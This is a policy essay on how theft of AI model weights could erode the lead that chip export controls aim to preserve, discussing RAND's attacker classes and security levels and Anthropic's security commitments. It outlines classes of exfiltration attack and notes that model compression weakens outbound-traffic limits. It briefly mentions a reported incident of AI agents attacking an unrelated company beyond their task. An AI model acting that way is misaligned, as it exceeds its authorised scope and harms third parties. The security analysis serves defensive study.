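# Theft of AI model weights and the safety margin that chip export controls are meant to buy

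## Why would stolen AI models matter to chip export controls?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery that makes them. Supporters of these export controls usually talk about military power. Some who worry mainly about AI itself add that the controls keep American developers ahead, which lets them slow down to make their systems safe without falling behind. This reasoning assumes that a rival needs a great many chips to get a powerful model, but a spy can copy a finished model without them.

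### Weights, training and inference

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model over huge quantities of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what they want. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months. Using the finished model to produce answers or do work is called inference. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but serving millions of users is expensive.

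A trained AI model can be used without repeating the training. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, that "there isn't source code, there's just a bunch of numbers". Anyone who has the numbers can copy them like any other file, run the model, and train it further to change how it behaves.

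Some chips are better suited to inference than to training. In the same interview, Amodei described the H20, which Nvidia could then legally sell in China, as good for inference but unsuitable for training. He still wanted the US government to ban its sale there because newer models rely increasingly on inference.

### The controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, issued the first chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The 2022 version set a limit on computing power combined with the speed at which chips exchange data. The H800, a chip with slower links, fell below that limit and was sold to China in large numbers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the 2023 version therefore replaced link speed with "performance density", roughly computing power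 per unit of chip area. The 2023 version also covered more chipmaking equipment and more countries through which chips might reach China.

These rules work mostly through licences, so their effect depends largely on how readily BIS grants them. For Nvidia's H200, the agency presumed refusal until January 2026, when it began judging applications case by case. President Trump had announced the change a month earlier, with a 25 percent cut for the US government. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained banned. Sellers also had to keep shipments to China below half of what they shipped to American customers and have the chips independently tested in the United States.

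BIS then approved many chips for China, but few arrived. Records that a House committee released in November show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Beijing also worries that chips routed through American territory might carry hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

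Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Then on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping, although it may still sell the H200 to China under licence. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which gives these figures, notes that Nvidia has not explained the halt or said whether it is permanent.

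Chinese companies could also rent compute, the processing power of AI chips. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought American chips and sold time on them to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this trade as apparently lawful under the rules as BIS then enforced them. BIS moved against it on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is very little compared with the around 50,000 chips of various kinds that Amodei, relying on an outside analyst's unconfirmed count, thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone had at the start of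 2025.

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. That regulation had put an export control on the weights of advanced models themselves, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. I don't think the repeal matters much for theft, because someone stealing weights would not have applied for an export licence anyway.

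### From chips to time

The safety case for the controls runs in four steps:

1. The controls leave China with fewer advanced chips.
2. American developers therefore have more compute than Chinese ones.
3. More compute makes for better models, so Chinese developers trail by some number of months.
4. American developers can spend some of those months on safety without being overtaken.

The lead is how far the follower trails, measured in months of progress at the leader's pace. The safety margin is how long the leader could slow down or pause to do safety work before the follower catches up.

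Amodei made nearly this argument in the ChinaTalk interview. If the two countries are neck and neck, he said, neither has much reason to hold back, because the economic and military value of the next model is too great. A law can slow all the American companies together, but no law binds both the United States and China, and he was sceptical, though not dismissive, about an agreement between them. He accepted the usual objection to safety legislation, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and his answer was to widen the gap. A country can stay ahead by accelerating, which uses up the time it has for being careful, or by holding its rival back, which does not. "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years", he said of a hypothetical two-year lead, though he also said that the attempt might be futile.

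Amodei thought export controls could stop China from buying a million chips, because a deal approaching $100 billion is hard to hide. He assumed there would be smuggling and did not expect the controls to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands. He expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up over 10 to 15 years, which would be too late to matter if the critical period falls between 2026 and 2030.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, put the American compute advantage at ten to one and equated this with a lead of one to two years. The lead is this short because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If leading developers multiply their training compute by ten every year, a follower with a tenth of the compute is one year behind. If they multiply it by a little over three,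 the follower is two years behind. This calculation is crude, since it leaves out differences in skill and everything the follower can learn from the leader.

The measured gap is smaller than the compute ratio suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it six and a half months behind, based on how long ago American models reached the test scores of China's best models today. The ChinaTalk analysis also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely behind American developers, which is within the range the compute ratio suggests. If that estimate is about right, the US has already lost roughly half the lead it would have if China relied only on its own resources.

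Nineteen months after the interview, Amodei (2026) explicitly called for a slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI systems had begun to help build their successors faster and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned task. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that models are now worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

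A lead of six or seven months is too short for a slowdown of a year or two. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei acknowledges the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves. The last step of his plan is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and meanwhile he wants the lead protected. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised copying of models through their outputs. Amodei, the best-known advocate of the argument, therefore already treats chip controls and protecting weights as parts of one policy.

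Amodei's 2025 proportion was six months out of two years, or a quarter. A quarter of today's gap of six and a half months is about seven weeks. Anthropic's own delay is close to that. In a post of 30 November, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces, Amodei said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

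The argument that chip controls buy time for safety work faces objections even if nobody steals a model. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, complains that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column draws on a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. That seems right about the laggard's motives, but the controls only have to slow the sprint until the safety work is done, so the objection is strongest against a long pause.

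The ChinaTalk analysis, by contrast, suggests that American developers could delay releasing their models without losing a month of their lead for each month of delay. Suppose that following these developers closely is worth six months of progress to China. If the developers then hold each new model back for six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Theft would undermine this, because a thief who takes an unreleased model, one that its developer uses or tests only internally, gets what the delay was supposed to withhold.

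The safety argument for chip export controls also assumes that the United States would use a lead to improve safety. That is doubtful under a president who says that "whoever wins AI wins", but we can accept it for the sake of argument.

### Where theft breaks the chain

After a successful theft, China has no more chips than before, and American developers still have more compute. But that advantage no longer gives them a lead, because China now has the weights they used their chips to train. Amodei recognized this problem in 2025 and did not want a very powerful model to reach China "by being stolen" or through open release.

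He also gave the main reason to think the damage has limits. With enough chips, he said, "you can make model after model". A follower that steals one model needs chips to run it and more chips to train a successor, while the original developer keeps making new models. The theft therefore moves the follower forward only once, and how long the gain lasts depends on what the follower can do with the model before it goes out of date.

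Theft is also only one of the ways in which a lead leaks:

- Weight theft means copying the file itself without permission, whether by hacking, through an insider or by getting physical access to the machines.
- Distillation means training another model on the outputs of the first, which copies some of its abilities but not its weights, and which still takes training chips.
- The loss of algorithmic secrets means that unpublished know-how about designing and training models gets out, which makes a rival's own chips go further but does not hand over a finished model.

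How much weight theft weakens the case for chip controls depends on how likely a theft is and how many months of lead it would remove. Multiplying the two gives an average loss, which is a poor guide for a government planning a pause. A one-in-ten chance of losing six months averages out to less than three weeks, which sounds tolerable, but a government that plans a six-month pause would face a one-in-ten chance of losing all the time it needs. It may not know that the time is gone, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

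## What do RAND's five security levels measure?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number.

RAND (2024) focuses on weights partly because a thief who has them needs little else. It lists only two other requirements, the compute to run the model and the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights). A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets, because the files are large (terabytes for the biggest models of 2024) and most people who use a model never need to read them directly.

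### Five attackers, five levels

| Class | People and time | Budget | What the operation starts with | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
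| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but do have access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State help as in OC4, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

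These classes describe single operations rather than organisations. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for the handful it cares about most. The same Chinese intelligence service could therefore appear in either row, depending on how much Beijing wanted a particular model.

A state such as China would have little trouble staffing an OC5 operation. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and 1,000 people would be less than 1% of them. Money is a tighter limit. A billion dollars is about a quarter of what the US Defense Department set aside for cyber operations in 2020, although a state would spread the cost over several years.

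OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. The two have almost nothing in common, and Nevo and colleagues group them only because defending against either takes a similar investment. An employee who works for a foreign state belongs in a higher class, since each class includes the capabilities of those below it.

RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, so some of the best-funded attacks may still succeed.

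### How the experts scored the attacks

Nevo and colleagues list 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines (four methods)
- misusing genuine passwords and other credentials (four)
- defeating the system that controls access (four)
- getting round that system, for example by finding a less secure copy (three)
- attacks particular to AI, among them distillation (five)
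- reaching data or networks that are normally out of reach, for example by eavesdropping (three)
- physical access to machines (seven)
- attacks through suppliers (three)
- human intelligence, such as bribery (five)

The researchers listed a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

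RAND drew on interviews with 32 people to judge how feasible each attack method is for each class of attacker. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security staff, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers asked for scores, showed the experts a draft, took corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so the result is a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. The researchers disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

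A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 for 20 to 40 percent, 3 for 40 to 60 percent, 4 for 60 to 80 percent and 5 for anything higher. Eight of the 38 rows, with the methods in plainer words, look like this:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside software that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
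| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Having many undiscovered software flaws to hand | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Organised criminals and insiders are about as good as an ordinary state operation at deception and bribery. States pull ahead when an attack takes patience or an apparatus that money alone does not buy quickly. Across all 38 methods, OC3 gets the top score on two, OC4 on nine and OC5 on 20, including all five kinds of human intelligence. Nine methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes. (The text of the report puts this number at eight and the summary at "about a dozen", but the table has nine.)

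Security analysts often rate a system by what it would cost to break in, for example $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state has usually paid for such tools already and can use them many times, so each additional operation costs it much less than the full price.

Each score covers a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. For methods that exist to beat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so the scores are not chances of theft. Getting an agent hired, for example, counts even if the agent never gets near the file.

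The experts also had to consider whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of an attack if the theft required it. This makes the 4 for an armed break-in look too high, because it would mean that a leading state would more likely than not send armed people into a company's premises if it had to, and succeed. Willingness matters less for most of the other rows, because intelligence services routinely use deception and wiretapping.

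### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Nevo and colleagues used these scores to draw up a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures that a company at that level would probably need. Generally, a defence against an attack first appears in the list for the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that attack. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each list includes everything in the lists below it.

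SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern software and cloud providers with sensible settings. SL2 means following the industry's best practice everywhere, including keeping weights on servers and off laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

At SL3 the company keeps its weights in central, restricted storage on dedicated machines and gives fewer people access. Those people work through software that makes the weights harder to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs a programme to catch insider threats and monitors its whole supply chain, including air conditioners. It pays an elite outside team to attack it and gives that team its designs and code.

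SL4 moves trust from software to hardware. The company isolates the storage that holds the weights and installs devices that physically limit how fast data can leave. This works because the weights are much larger than the model's normal output. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy, which gives defenders time to notice. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot simply read them from memory. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and lets its security team put security ahead of what other departments want.

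At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, apart from copies in production use. Nobody enters unsupervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret material. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If an important system fails, the company leaves it down rather than let an engineer plug in an outside device to fix it. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

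In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", mainly because commercial models have to be connected to the internet for customers to use them. A company can keep a model offline while training or studying it, but the researchers thought that no off-the-shelf product or standard industry practice could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. They did not think the problem was permanent. They left out measures that would need novel research, gave five years as an example of how long the work might take, and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

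In principle, an unreleased model should therefore be easier to protect than a released one. That would help a developer who holds back a model to gain time. But the developer's researchers and engineers may still want to use the model every day, and an isolated network makes this slow and awkward.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to restrict access to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly over limits on how fast data can leave the system, which some considered a cheap and powerful defence and others thought would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

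### Limits of the scale

The scale is weakest where a state is the attacker. Nevo and colleagues found that the experts largely agreed about classes OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. The experts also mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about spying, physical access and attacks through suppliers, where states have the greatest advantage. There is little public evidence to settle these disagreements. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

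Secrecy probably makes the scores too low, because people outside intelligence services can't score methods they don't know about. But the scores are for a victim with only SL1 protection, so many of them will be too high for a company with better defences. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

The scale gives no yearly probability of theft either. A theft usually takes several steps, and if three independent steps each had a 70 percent chance of success, all three would succeed only about a third of the time. But a thief can try another route if the first fails, and a state can try again later. Nevo and colleagues note that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, but they do not estimate how many attempts a company should expect.

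The risk of theft depends heavily on the number of attempts. A company that stops 95 percent of standard state operations would easily satisfy the SL4 definition, but if each operation were independent, a state that tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from the ones they catch and attackers learn from their failures. Still, "SL4" could describe a company that will probably keep its weights for a decade or one that will probably lose them within a year, depending on how often states try.

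A level also describes a whole system. Nevo and colleagues considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. A weakness in any one setting can defeat the protections in the others, because a thief can take the less secure copy. Similarly, more spending on network defences does not make up for an employee who accepts a bribe.

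Outsiders can rarely check whether a company meets a security level. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish much of what they know about their own security, and describes judging whether a real system meets a level as "challenging and even controversial". A company's claim to meet a level can also be ambiguous, because the levels are defined by which attackers a system can stop, while the benchmarks list measures that the researchers thought would stop them. A company that claims SL3 may mean only that it has adopted the listed measures. Nevo and colleagues say that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

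The scores describe conditions in 2024, and the researchers marked seven methods, five of them specific to AI, as likely to change very quickly. The definitions of the attackers should stay useful for longer, because they compare an operation's capability with that of a team of a certain size. If AI tools let one person do the work of ten experienced hackers, that person's operation would move up towards OC3 under the existing definitions, and a company would need more security against the same people.

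The scale is still useful for comparing defences and finding gaps in them. A company that clearly falls short of the SL4 benchmark should not expect to stop a state that is seriously trying to steal its weights. Meeting the benchmark gives a company reasonable grounds to think it could stop most such attempts, but nobody can put a percentage on that without outside evidence about how often states attack and how often they succeed.

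### Why know-how is harder to contain

In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five "insight security levels" for unpublished techniques. The levels cover methods used before and during training, methods for improving a model afterwards, and ways of running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. To reach each level, a company first needs the matching protection for its weights and then adds further measures.

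Know-how, unlike weights, is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the valuable part may be very small. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting how fast data leaves a building would not prevent such a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume its most valuable ideas are the hardest to steal.

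The later study lists 44 attack methods, 38 from the earlier study and six new ones. The new ones include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and learning from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, because these rely on the company's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. They worried most about intelligence gathering from people, including employees who talk too much at conferences.

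This may partly reflect who took part. Of the 20 participants, three specialized in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. But conversation is probably still a serious risk for secrets that fit into a few sentences.

The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second insight level, a company tells only the teams that need to know. The third level makes the divisions formal, the fourth enforces them with encryption, and the fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The fifth also bans remote work, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so a company that followed these rules might protect its lead but slow the research that produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts agreed that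 strong measures were needed and had drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks.

A stolen training method, unlike a stolen model, can improve every model the thief makes afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A country short of chips would therefore want the methods as well as the models. Much of that progress was public, however, so the figure doesn't measure what a thief would gain, which the researchers did not try to estimate. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

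## How well are frontier weights protected today?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop a sophisticated insider or a state that attacks through previously unknown software flaws. On RAND's scale, that would put every frontier developer below SL4, the level meant to stop an ordinary state operation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the report, adds that the company's current protections aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies.

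Anthropic's admission about its own security is believable, since companies seldom gain by understating their security. Its claim about other companies is weaker, because it can't inspect the systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and its own shortfall looks better if they share it.

### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic has its own scale of safeguards, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which is separate from RAND's similarly named scale. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The model did better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed stronger safeguards, though the company had not established that it did.

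Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists which thieves ASL-3 security is meant to stop and which are out of scope. The middle column below gives the nearest RAND class for each. These matches are inferred from Anthropic's and RAND's definitions and are not Anthropic's own.

| Attacker | Nearest RAND class | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | OC1 or OC2 | Yes |
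| Criminal hacking groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | OC3 | Yes |
| State-sponsored hackers using broad, untargeted methods | OC2 or OC3 | Yes |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | OC3 | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | OC3 | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | OC4 | No |
| State operations aimed at Anthropic, including through its employees | OC4 or OC5 | No |

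Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promises somewhat less protection than SL3 requires. RAND's third class of attacker includes a disgruntled researcher, and many researchers at an AI company can probably request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic calls anyone with that access a "sophisticated insider", even if their methods are simple, and doesn't claim to stop them.

Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the broadening "a minor revision" in its published history of the policy. But Anthropic made the change in the same month it released Opus 4, and the change removed a promise about the people who can reach the weights most easily.

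Anthropic also explains why ASL-3 leaves out state attackers. The standard exists mainly to keep a model from helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. A state that wants such weapons already has experts, and Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that a stolen copy would add little to the harm a state could do. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it has no bearing on the lead over China, and a government that relies on chip controls to gain time has to worry most about theft by states.

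Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company devices block software that Anthropic hasn't approved. In 2025, 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related roles, and the company had expected to need 5 to 10 percent. Much of this matches RAND's benchmark for SL3.

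Anthropic's August 2026 list has ten controls, one of which makes privileged users of its cloud systems prove their identity again every hour. According to ai.rud.is, the company redacted its caveats to six of the ten and did not say which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

### SL4 as a recommendation

Anthropic refers to RAND's SL4 only as a goal for the whole industry. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it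 thinks would be bad for safety.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for all developers. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts a team needs to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

For the weapons models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the research models, it plans to explore unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. Anthropic had launched the exploratory projects by April 2026. They may eventually produce better security than SL4, but they don't commit the company to reaching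 SL4 by any date.

AI models may be close to the research threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. But its best tests of this ability had become too easy to be very informative, according to ai.rud.is, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration. The first model that requires SL4 could well arrive before any developer has reached that level.

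Anthropic makes one firmer promise that bears directly on the safety margin. If it has or will soon have a model of this kind, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained. The promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it could lapse if the company discovered a theft. If the theft went undiscovered, Anthropic might keep waiting while a rival used the stolen model.

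### The dispute over cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host copies of Claude's weights in their data centres, where some of their staff can physically reach the hardware. Critics have argued that this breached Anthropic's own ASL-3 commitment.

The critics base their case on the wording of the 2025 policy, in which Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The three cloud companies also develop AI, so they have a commercial motive to steal a competitor's model. With a senior executive's approval, a team from one of them could get almost unlimited access to the machines. The critics say none of the policy's exceptions would apply, because the team wouldn't work for a state or need any new software flaws.

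Anthropic's side replied that anyone with authorised access to the machines is an insider, whoever employs them, and that the May 2025 change had put insiders with access out of scope. Authorised people are hard to defend against wherever they work, and companies already have their own reasons to vet them and limit their number. Anthropic's side also pointed out that the main worry about models at this level was terrorists and other small groups, not rival companies.

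The critics' reading fits the text better. In the wording that Anthropic reproduces, the footnote about insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and a separate requirement covers models on partners' machines. Most readers would place a Google technician under the partner requirement.

The theft the critics describe is unlikely, though, because it would be a serious crime and a cloud company that got caught would put a far larger business at risk. The critics can fairly object that Anthropic promised to stop certain kinds of attacker regardless of motive, but that doesn't make the theft more likely.

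Anthropic requires its partners to have security equivalent to its own, including protection against their own insiders, approval before anyone gets access, and records of who got it. These measures should help against a rogue technician but would do much less against a partner's leadership, which manages the people who run them.

Anthropic now describes the aim more loosely. For models at the ASL-3 threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. This standard doesn't cover theft by a large cloud company, so it is closer to what Anthropic's side said the old policy meant.

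A targeted state operation is out of scope on either reading of the wording, so the dispute doesn't affect the lead over China. It matters more that people outside Anthropic could also help a thief. A Chinese intelligence service could try to recruit a technician at a cloud provider instead of a researcher at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to defend, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

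### How the size of the file helps

Anthropic describes most of its controls as good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations. The exception takes advantage of the weights' large file size by limiting how much data can leave the secure systems that hold them.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the company limits data leaving the system that stores them to one gigabyte a day. Copying them over the network would then take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be out of date long before the thief finished.

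To steal the file within two months, a thief would have to transfer about 33 gigabytes a day, which should stand out if the system normally sends one gigabyte. Anthropic says its security systems can then block the suspicious traffic. It hopes to make the limits on outbound traffic low enough to protect the weights even from an attacker who has already broken into much of its network, when few other defences still help.

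A low limit on outgoing data is hardest to set for a model that serves customers, because its answers to them count toward the limit. A page of plain text is roughly three kilobytes, so sending one page a day to each of a million customers takes three gigabytes a day. A limit of one gigabyte a day is more realistic for a model that only a few researchers use.

That should make unreleased models easier to protect, but a developer may have many of them, and each is another large file to secure. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and at least one of these was stronger than the models it sold.

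In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Low limits on most connections achieve little if one connection is overlooked. They also don't stop someone with physical access to the machine, which is why such access matters so much in the dispute over cloud providers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that research on compressing models weakens the protection further. Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection.

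### How outsiders rate the companies

In *Security Forecast* (2025), written to accompany the scenario AI 2027, Romeo Dean rated how well several developers protected their weights in December 2024. He put startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. His test is stricter than RAND's. To reach a level, a company must have a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of the matching level who tries to steal its weights in under two months. He thought insiders were the main obstacle to a higher rating for the startups, because he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could work with weights in their daily research.

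Dean expected American companies to remain at level 2 until 2026 because giving researchers broad access was useful. He thought the main step to level 3 would be restricting fast connections out of data centres. Anthropic introduced its preliminary limits only a month after he published, so he was too pessimistic on that point about at least one company. But level 3 also requires stopping insiders, and in August 2026 Anthropic still did not claim to stop those who had access to the weights, so it probably still does not meet Dean's definition of level 3.

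Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly more generous estimate in her talk *Security* (2025). She helps lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible for American developers. She thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her own estimate, because the companies don't publish their security levels. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company that allows this doesn't meet RAND's benchmark even for SL2.

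Both ratings are about a year and a half old, and the companies have had time to improve. In August 2026, Anthropic said that developers fall short against states and sophisticated insiders, but it did not indicate whether a particular competitor is just below SL4 or still at SL2.

For a thief, the typical company matters less than the least secure one with a good enough model. If five developers have similarly capable models and four of them reach SL4, a state can target the fifth. Thiergart's remark that some companies were much lower may therefore be a better guide to the risk than her estimate for the majority.

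### What the 2026 agent incidents show

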